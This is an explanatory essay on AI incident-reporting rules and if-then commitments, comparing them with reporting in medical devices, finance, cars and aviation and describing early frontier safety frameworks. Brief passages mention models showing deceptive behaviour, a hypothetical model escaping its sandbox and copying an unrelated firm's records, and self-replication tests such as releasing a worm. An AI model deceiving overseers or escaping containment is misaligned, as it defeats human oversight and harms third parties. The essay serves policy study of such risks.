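# Pre-committed responses and incident-reporting rules for AI: whether they turn incidents into action

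## The steps between an AI incident and a response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the public interest, or nearly does. Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority when one occurs. Pre-committed responses are promises or laws that set in advance what a company or government will do if a particular danger appears, so that nobody has to decide under pressure. Without them, very little makes anyone act when an AI system does something dangerous. A series of decisions separates the incident from any change in how the system runs, and the company that built the system makes most of them.

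The rules mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use for training or by their revenue. The European Union and several American states have passed reporting laws since 2024, and several developers have published their own promises.

### From the event to an action

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a case that illustrates these steps. A developer has released a model to the public, and somebody is using it for guidance in carrying out an attack on an electricity substation. The attack involves secretly intercepting the traffic between two machines.

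Before anyone can respond to an incident, someone has to notice it. Developers run automated filters on their models' inputs and outputs, along with slower, more thorough checks on stored logs, and staff sort the real alerts from the false alarms. Developers choose how sensitive to make the filters, and more sensitive filters take more staff time. The filters also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that detecting loss of control, where human oversight fails to hold back an autonomous system, depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.

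Then someone has to connect the event to the AI. Suppose the substation fails. The electricity company sees a fault in its network and the developer has a log of a conversation, but until somebody connects the two, the failure looks like an ordinary power cut. *The Need for Crisis Preparedness as an Arm of AI Governance*, an essay on emergency planning, lists attribution as one way AI crises differ from older emergencies. Another is speed, since an AI failure could spread across networks in minutes, while an industrial accident takes hours or days. The victim's investigators can establish that an attack took place, but the developer usually holds the evidence about the model's part in it. Even with access to the logs, people can disagree about whether the model made the attack possible or only saved a competent attacker some time.

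The next step is to classify the incident against a threshold, the level of capability or harm at which a duty begins to apply. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Ortega objects that staff cannot apply this test quickly. If a developer learns that its system will amplify an attack on a water treatment plant, the people on call may know nothing about water plants and have to guess what is plausible.

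Ortega proposes instead to do most of the classifying before release. The developer writes a structured argument that its model poses no unacceptable risk to national security, broken into specific claims with evidence for each. An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims. If the developer had claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, the substation case would plainly count. This test is clearer, but it still involves discretion, which the developer exercises earlier, when choosing its claims. Ortega concedes that a developer that claims less will have less to report, and suggests that a government agency review the argument and insist on broad claims. The proposal doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

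Classification also determines whether a near miss, an event that could have caused the harm a rule covers but did not, counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts near misses as incidents, but many legal definitions do not. If the police arrest the attacker an hour before the substation would have failed, a rule that covers only completed harm does not require the developer to report anything.

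Once the developer accepts that an event qualifies, it must report the event within a set time of learning about it. Ortega proposes 24 hours, which gives the authorities a chance to contain the incident but leaves engineers little time to understand it. The company still has some say over when it "learned" of the event, since its security team may suspect a problem on Monday but not treat it as a finding until Thursday. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan add in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that companies are unsure what legal liability they take on by documenting an incident, which gives them a reason to write less down. Broad or ambiguous duties can also discourage reporters or overwhelm the system with poor reports, according to Gailmard, Spence and colleagues in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would begin with mandatory reports of a few severe, narrowly defined events.

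The recipient then has to decide what the report means, usually knowing much less than the sender. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in the developer Anthropic. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count can mean that systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or just that more people report. According to Wei and Heim, regulators also sometimes avoid inviting reports because they fear the reports will make them look bad.

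All of this can go well and still produce no action, because a law can require a company to report an incident without requiring anyone to respond. Wei and Heim treat what follows a report as a separate design choice. The recipient might share the information with other companies, publish it, audit the sender or take regulatory action. Ortega would close part of this gap by giving the agency legal powers to demand access to the model and to internal documents, find the root cause, and compel every relevant developer to change its safety procedures. But the agency would coordinate emergency containment only "if appropriate", and would choose which incidents to investigate by criteria that Ortega does not set. Somani and colleagues found the same gap in existing plans for loss of control, which set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

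### Triggers before the event

A rule can require a response before any incident occurs, based on a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, often with its safeguards removed. Testers commonly run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting outside systems. A test result or an event can serve as a tripwire, an observable sign that people have agreed in advance will require a response. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a model reaches a stated capability. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

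Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, worked through a version of this promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests more than 10% as "substantial", and imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

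Nobody can test the "if" condition directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a weapon. Developers therefore use substitutes, from laboratory tasks with harmless materials to written questions about biology. The substitutes that take little effort to run are easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could help with a real weapon. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with the response beginning when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived. The tester still has a lot of influence over the result. A model may do badly only because nobody prompted it well or gave it the right tools, or do well because it memorised similar problems. A developer that runs its own tests also decides whether the capability is near enough to trigger the response.

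A capability trigger works before anyone is hurt, but it covers only dangers that somebody thought to test for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values event reporting because it lets regulators learn of new risks without having specified the harms in advance. However, something must already have gone wrong, or nearly so, before there is an event to report. The two can work together. Transformer, an AI news outlet, describes a proposal by a group of prominent researchers for a policy blueprint that would attach candidate responses to both model capabilities and demonstrated harms.

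Some people expect a warning shot to prompt action even without such a blueprint. A warning shot is a limited incident that reveals a larger danger in time for people to act on it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists events that might trigger a halt in AI development, including a small disaster, an AI slowly accumulating resources, and an AI that tries something harmful and fails. It also observes that people interpret the same evidence of risk differently, which is a problem for anyone counting on a warning shot to alarm everyone.

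*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, based on a mathematical model of a race between developers. In the model, a disaster causes the leader and the follower the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the loss therefore doesn't change the choice. It even gives a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's a new reason to hurry. The result depends heavily on the loss being equal. If an incident hurt mainly one company, for instance through lawsuits, the loss would not cancel out, and the paper itself suggests liability rules as a way to change the race.

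### Committing in advance

The main argument for deciding on a response early is that stopping will be hard when the time comes. A company may sincerely intend to stop if its model turns out to be dangerous, but by then it will have spent the money, its rivals will be close behind, customers will be waiting, and the evidence will probably be ambiguous enough to support another month of work. Each exception can look reasonable by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a similar example of a government that refuses to negotiate with hostage-takers, which may sacrifice lives in one case but save more over the years through its reputation. The policy works only if the government keeps to it even when breaking it looks humane.

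*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a thought experiment in which someone in 2020 lists the signs that should halt AI development. The list would have included deceptive behaviour by a model, which models have since shown, yet development continued. The post concludes that companies should honour the commitments they would have made. Another possible conclusion is that people in 2020 would have chosen poor triggers, and the thought experiment cannot show which conclusion is right.

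Advance commitments also have the advantage of not requiring a forecast. Experts' estimates of when powerful AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) credits if-then commitments with fixing who acts and how without predicting when. People who expect the danger next year can agree to the same commitment as sceptics who expect it never to come, because the sceptics expect to pay for little more than the tests.

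Karnofsky has also made much of the opposing case, for discretion. The Carnegie Endowment paper already warned that the tests of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and that a rule of this kind is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. By February 2026 Karnofsky was working on safety policy at Anthropic and had become more doubtful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining why the company had loosened that policy, Karnofsky argues that firm promises can leave a company "bound to things that aren't actually good for safety", and that staff who think a required measure is pointless will comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. Karnofsky also describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. A company that stops there alone may persuade no one and lose ground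 to less careful rivals.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. In his post, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he maintains that it made no unreasonable calls. If that is right, attaching a harsher consequence to a test can make its result less trustworthy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, outside observers Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasoning but worry about the effect on other developers.

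Critics answered that the looser policy gives up what made the promise valuable. One of them, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Both sides have a point, but the argument from pressure supports the looser policy less than it seems to. Dropping the consequence relieves the pressure on the test, but the same financial and competitive pressure remains on the later decision about whether to stop. That pressure is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company interpret the test results. Williams and Freund complain that under the new policy Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

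### Reclassification and coverage gaps

When a dangerous event or test result leads to nothing, there are two quite different explanations, and from outside they can look identical.

Reclassification means describing an event or capability, or redrawing a threshold, so that a rule that would have applied no longer does. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that can break into a company network on its own. In a sandbox test, its new model completes a break-in with no help except that a tester once restarts a frozen program. The developer records the result as "human-assisted" and releases the model. It could also have avoided the restriction by rewriting the promise a week later to cover only break-ins to well-defended networks.

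A coverage gap occurs when a rule's text doesn't cover an event, so nobody needs to reclassify the event to keep it outside the rule. Suppose a law requires developers to report any incident in which an AI system kills or injures someone or shuts down critical infrastructure. During a test, a model escapes its sandbox and copies the staff records of an unrelated payroll firm. Nobody is hurt and no critical infrastructure shuts down, so the developer's lawyer correctly concludes that no report is required. An actual example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which fell outside California's reporting rule.

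These cases need different remedies. An independent assessor might have stopped the developer in the first example, but only a redrafted law would help with the payroll firm. A fair way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether an impartial reader, given the same facts and the rule as written at the time, would have applied it. This is hard to judge when the rule depends on words like "significant" or "plausible", or when only the company has the facts.

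## Before AI: reporting thresholds in medicine, transport and finance

Companies in several older industries have to report incidents to a government agency, but they judge for themselves which incidents are serious enough to report. Researchers have reviewed some of these judgements and found many misfiled, late and missing reports. Proof of deliberate evasion is rarer, mostly because researchers could see what a company filed but not why.

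### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer usually has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that one of its medical devices malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The reporter marks the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The rule leaves little room for judgement about deaths, because the reporter must choose "death" if the device may have contributed to one or if the cause of death is unknown.

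In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) checked how often reporters classified patient deaths as deaths. They searched the FDA's database from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", and found 290,141 reports that seemed to involve a death or serious injury. Reporters had marked 52.1% of these as deaths. The researchers read a sample of the rest and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. That implies about 31,500 deaths were filed under another heading, or 17% of all the deaths they identified. The share can be higher for a single product. For the MitraClip, a heart implant, 97 of 392 deaths were filed as injuries or malfunctions, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

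The heading matters because the FDA reads every report marked as a death and, according to the journalists' consortium ICIJ, doesn't have the staff to read most of the rest. But the misfiled deaths don't look much like concealment, because in each case the reporter wrote in the same form that the patient died. Some of the 17% may be correctly filed, if the reporter had good reason to think the device played no part. Error and ambiguity explain these numbers better than deliberate misfiling does, although a manufacturer that knows which reports the FDA reads has little incentive to fix the errors. The method also can't detect a death that the reporter left out.

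Late reporting is easier to measure than misfiling because the deadline is a number. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the report arrived. Of the reports, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived between one and six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived even later than that.

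The study shows that 600,497 reports, or 13.5%, were late. The release opens with a larger figure, 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, and Healthcare Purchasing News based the headline of *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (2025) on it. More than half of those 1.2 million reports had missing or invalid dates, so they may or may not have been late. Manufacturers were late in reporting about 7% of deaths, 13% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions, so they seem to have reported the worst events more quickly.

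Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Most companies met the deadline, so it is hard to blame the deadline itself. One of the three, BD, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records after a 2020 inspection. If so, BD had failed to recognise reportable events when they happened, and the late reports exist partly because it later checked its records. MedTech Dive also describes the case of Philips, which recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021. That case looks much less like a clerical problem, because journalists found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about the machines before it notified the FDA.

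The FDA also added to the confusion by letting manufacturers file some malfunction reports for years in a separate database that the public couldn't see. Still, the system does lead to action. Of 93 safety warnings about devices, 44 began with direct reports to the FDA, more than with any other source. About half of the 93 warnings only recommended more caution, and 12 led to the complete withdrawal of a device.

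### Cyber incidents at public companies

Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required public companies to disclose "material" cyber incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company must disclose a material incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company has no deadline until it makes that decision, though the rule forbids "unreasonable delay" in making it. Companies can disclose other incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01.

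In the first months, many companies used Item 1.05 for incidents that they described as immaterial or hadn't yet assessed. In a statement, the director of the SEC division that oversees company filings asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01 instead, so that investors would not confuse them with material ones (Gerding, 2024, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). The statement had no legal force, but SEC staff followed it with 14 letters to companies that had filed.

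Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, counted disclosures before and after the statement. The number of companies using Item 1.05, the mandatory heading, fell from 17 to nine, while the number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. Item 1.05's share of disclosures therefore fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter, although three companies used both headings for the same incident, which slightly affects the shares. The number of disclosures per month hardly changed. Morrison (2025), in *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, cites another law firm's count, in which Item 1.05 had 51% of filings over the whole period. Much of the difference is probably because that count is of filings, and half of the companies that used Item 1.05 later filed amendments.

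The details suggest that companies reclassified their filings mostly because the regulator asked them to, not to avoid the word "material". Before the statement, only two of the 17 companies named a material impact in their first filing under Item 1.05. Afterwards five of the nine did, which was closer to the heading's intended use. Hunton, another law firm, concluded that the staff had set a fairly high bar for Item 1.05.

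Even a company that chose the stricter heading could get it wrong. In July 2024 AT&T used Item 1.05 to disclose that hackers had stolen phone and text records for nearly all of its customers, adding that it did not yet know whether the theft would hurt its finances. The SEC staff questioned the choice and rejected AT&T's view that an incident can be material without a material impact to describe. Yet two months before AT&T's filing, Gerding had written that an incident can be so significant that a company should file under Item 1.05 before it knows the impact.

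None of this shows how many material incidents companies never disclosed. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than the frequency of attacks would suggest. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), Debevoise had counted only 29 companies disclosing under Item 1.05 by May 2026, against 50 under Item 8.01, and few of the voluntary disclosures led to a finding that the incident was material. Outsiders can't tell from the filings whether most of those incidents were minor or the companies judged them leniently, because the companies hold the evidence.

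In January 2021, the bank Flagstar disclosed a cyberattack under Item 8.01 and wrote that it had no evidence of access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' social security numbers and account details. Flagstar paid $3.5 million almost four years later, in December 2024, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the bank's procedures didn't say who should judge materiality or by what criteria.

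### Car crashes and workplace injuries

A rule can avoid most of these arguments by naming physical facts, so that nobody has to decide whether a crash is "significant". In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system had been running within 30 seconds of the impact. A company had one day to report a crash if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a tow truck took the vehicle away.

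The order still depended on companies learning of crashes. In NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals learned of crashes mainly from customers' complaints. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers. A company that monitors its cars poorly can comply fully with the order and still look safe.

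From June 2025, NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and set a minimum of $1,000 in property damage for reporting minor crashes of fully automated systems. The changes spared companies some paperwork, but they also make a fall in reports after that date weak evidence of improved safety.

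Clear triggers don't guarantee honest descriptions either. The plainest case of gaming among these examples involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that operated driverless cars. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and another $500,000 when it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

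Many workplace injuries also never enter the official record. US employers must log an injury if it needs more than first aid, or if it causes time off or restricted duties, and the government surveys a sample of the logs to estimate a national total. Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the survey's records for Michigan in 1999–2001 against workers' compensation claims and other sources. The national system had missed 61% of the cases they found. They then used capture–recapture, a method that uses the overlap between sources to estimate how many cases all of them missed. This raised the figure to 68%.

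Some of this gap exists because an injury can qualify for compensation without belonging in the log. But the US Government Accountability Office (2009), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found direct signs of gaming when it surveyed occupational health practitioners. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment so that the injury would stay out of the log. Changing the treatment to keep an injury below the reporting threshold is harder for an auditor to catch afterwards than misdescribing the injury.

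### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation has a mandatory reporting system for accidents and a voluntary one for near misses. The voluntary system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hillside, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hillside. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

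The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff send reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing anything with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that pays for the system. The FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation that a pilot has reported within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA must have found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

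Under these terms, pilots have no reason to play an event down. They don't have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, and reporting it protects them. The system has collected more than two million reports, which lead to alerts about problems such as confusing charts and badly marked runways. These reports can't be used to measure how often anything happens, because they come only from people who chose to write. Pilots may also report mainly to get the protection. The system couldn't replace mandatory reporting either, since the protection doesn't cover accidents and crimes.

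### When a company gains by filing

A simple model helps to explain why these systems produce such different behaviour. Suppose that a company files a report only if silence would cost it more. Let *p* be the chance that the authority discovers an unreported event, *q* the chance that it then finds that the event was reportable, *F* the penalty, and *C* the cost of reporting, including legal work, staff time and bad publicity. The company files if

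*p* × *q* × *F* > *C*.

Suppose an unreported event has a 30% chance of being discovered, the authority then has a 50% chance of finding it reportable, and the penalty is $1 million, the most California's SB 53 allows for one violation. Staying silent costs the company $150,000 on average, so it won't report the event if reporting costs $500,000.

Doubling the penalty, doubling the chance of discovery, or making the rule clear enough to raise *q* to 100% would each raise the expected cost of silence to $300,000, which is still too low to make the company report. Even certain discovery would raise it only to $500,000, where the company is indifferent between reporting and staying silent. Reducing the cost of reporting works better here. If confidential treatment cut that cost to $100,000, the company would report with no change to the penalty. In aviation, a waived suspension can even make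 the cost of reporting negative.

Reputation changes the calculation. A company that discloses an event first avoids the damage of having somebody else expose it. Call this gain *B*. It matters only if the event would have come out anyway, so it also depends on *p*, but it doesn't depend on *q*, since customers and journalists may not care whether the event met a legal definition. The company now files if

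*p* × (*q* × *F* + *B*) > *C*.

With a gain of $2 million, the expected cost of silence rises from $150,000 to $750,000, and the company files.

| Case | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Does the company file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $150,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Penalty, clarity or discovery doubles | $300,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Confidential reporting | $150,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
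| Starting case with reputational gain | $750,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| With gain, penalty or clarity doubles | $900,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| With gain, discovery doubles to 60% | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| With gain, discovery falls to 15% | $375,000 | $500,000 | No |

Once reputation is included, the chance of discovery affects the decision most. Doubling it adds $750,000 to the cost of silence, while doubling the penalty adds $150,000. Halving the chance of discovery would stop the company from filing, but halving the penalty would not. These results depend on the chosen numbers, especially on a reputational gain that is larger than the likely penalty. The company may also get little credit for a confidential report, so a regulator can't assume that *C* will be low and *B* high at the same time.

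Some evidence suggests that *B* can be large. The companies that disclosed cyber incidents under Item 8.01 did so voluntarily, so fear of a penalty for leaving out a minor incident can't explain their filings. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests that they also wanted to protect themselves in case the incident later proved material. Cruise's two penalties came to $2 million, but California had already stopped its business there by suspending its driverless permits, partly because officials concluded that it had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

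The model fits the misfiled device deaths badly because it assumes that somebody made a calculation. A clerk who picks the wrong heading doesn't respond to a larger penalty. A better form, or an automatic check for the word "died", would probably help more. The model also treats the company as one person, but the engineer who notices an event may want to report it while the lawyer who assesses it may not.

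### The California report's lessons, and their limits for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, used several of these systems as models in June 2025. It acknowledges that compliance can be poor even when reporting is mandatory, as with reports of vaccine reactions. According to the report, reporting is likely to work best where companies and regulators both want to know about a risk, or where the law protects those who report. It adds that a company can report an event accurately only if it can detect it, as NHTSA's crash data showed.

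Like Gailmard and colleagues, the report recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms. The agency would then review the reports it receives and widen the criteria where it finds gaps. California did something similar with its data-breach law, which legislators have amended several times as new threats appeared. This approach is sensible if the revisions come quickly, but until they do, a narrow rule leaves gaps, and the agency can't learn from incidents that nobody has to report. The report therefore proposes a mixed system in which developers must report incidents and users can do so voluntarily. A user could then tell the agency about an event that the developer missed or classified differently, which raises the chance of discovery in the model.

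The report also suggests considering an exemption from some mandatory reporting for developers that test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it is a weaker suggestion because incident reports are valuable mainly for revealing what the tests missed.

The report recommends that agencies with expertise in the relevant field see incident reports and pass anonymised findings to other developers. According to the report, existing laws would probably provide many of the powers to respond. It also describes reading and investigating incident reports as expensive. Running the mandatory US system for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although the report concludes that the benefits probably exceed the cost.

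The comparison with older industries has several limits. A device report normally concerns one patient, while a single AI report can cover a very large number of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some entries described many users at once. Airlines also know how many flights they operate, but outsiders rarely know how many people use an AI system for a given purpose, so they can't easily turn a count of AI incidents into a rate.

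AI models also change much faster than medical devices. Among the 93 device warnings, the median time from a device's approval to the warning was ten years. AI developers replace their models within months, so a pattern that takes years to emerge from reports would describe a system that nobody uses any more.

Confidentiality would also be harder to provide for AI incident reports than for aviation reports. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their engineers could often guess which one had sent an anonymous report. A pilot also usually reports a personal mistake, while an AI company would be reporting on its main product. AI rules also give near misses less weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions them mainly as supporting data for a report on a serious incident.

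AI probably differs most from these fields in how likely an incident is to be discovered. When a patient dies, the family knows and the hospital has a record, and a car crash on a street has witnesses. When an AI model does something dangerous inside a developer's own test environment, the developer may hold the only evidence. The chance of discovery could be far below the 30% in the example. At 5%, the same company would stay silent even with the reputational gain and a $10 million penalty.

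## 2023–2024: the first if-then commitments and tripwire proposals

AI developers wrote the first if-then commitments themselves, when they held most of the evidence about what their models could do. The term comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which urged major AI companies to name the safety measures they would take if they found particular "red-line" capabilities in their models. The paper proposed these commitments as an interim measure until governments finished writing regulations, and called for independent scrutiny of them.

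A usable commitment has to specify a capability, a test for it, and the safeguards a developer needs before going further. It also has to specify what happens if the safeguards aren't ready, who interprets the test, and who can change the text. The first three companies to publish detailed policies worried about similar dangers but answered these last three questions quite differently.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

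Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in September. It worked on the policy with ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The policy covered only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model also had to cause the catastrophe directly, and it had to be one that would not have happened without the model.

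The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program belonged in ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 in ASL-2, the level for models that might produce some information about weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. ASL-3 was the first level with a real risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

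A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. One was to "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. The other was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's threshold for this second capability was passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One sample task was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and release it on a small network of badly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate.

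An outsider with access to the model could have repeated the autonomy test and checked the result. The misuse threshold had no such number because Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts what would count as a substantial increase. For both thresholds, the company would judge what the model could do without its training to refuse dangerous requests, since a thief could cheaply remove that training.

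Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a government could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, inside or outside the company, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying and failing to get help with causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to detect misuse automatically and have the model's inputs and outputs kept for at least 30 days.

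Under these requirements, Anthropic would have to stop training or delay the release if it could build a more capable model but could not yet protect it. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected ASL-3 to become a binding constraint within a year or two.

### The testing interval and the safety buffer

Developers test their models only at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to catch improvements from other sources. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more hardware, so a company that doubles its computing power and makes its methods twice as efficient has increased it fourfold.

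Anthropic also aimed to make the tests trigger early, when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model would reach ASL-3 at 600 units of compute, a sixfold buffer means that the test triggers at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just below the trigger, and doesn't test again until compute has grown fourfold, to 396 units. The second test triggers, and compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (600 ÷ 396) before the model became dangerous. If the buffer were only threefold, the model would become dangerous at 300 units, before the second test. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests.

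This arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing how far a test result is from the real danger. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for publishing them, since outsiders would probably never have found out. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

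If a test triggered under version 1.0 and the next level's security was already in place, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. But the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training.

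That last option was reasonable, because the early tests were bound to be crude, but it allowed Anthropic to replace a test that its own model had triggered. This is the most obvious opening for reclassification in the policy. The main protection was that Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company had set up to elect some of its directors. Anthropic also had to publish the change before acting on it.

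### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model would count as "high" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It would count as "critical" if it could do this for flaws of every severity in all software, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to keep refining them.

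Each model received one score without its safeguards and another with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore still release a model with dangerous abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough. Limiting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. This rule was more flexible than a ban on dangerous models, but it required OpenAI to make uncertain judgements about both what the model could do and how well the safeguards would hold.

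Google DeepMind (2024) followed in May with the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It listed seven "Critical Capability Levels", including the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat and to fully automate simple cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. In the company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described these risks as beyond the reach of existing models and said they expected to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

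The least developed part of DeepMind's framework was the response to a worrying test result. The company described several levels of security and deployment safeguards but had not yet decided which capability would require which level. After such a result, it would "formulate a response plan". If the safeguards weren't ready, it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could have responded with another test and still followed its framework.

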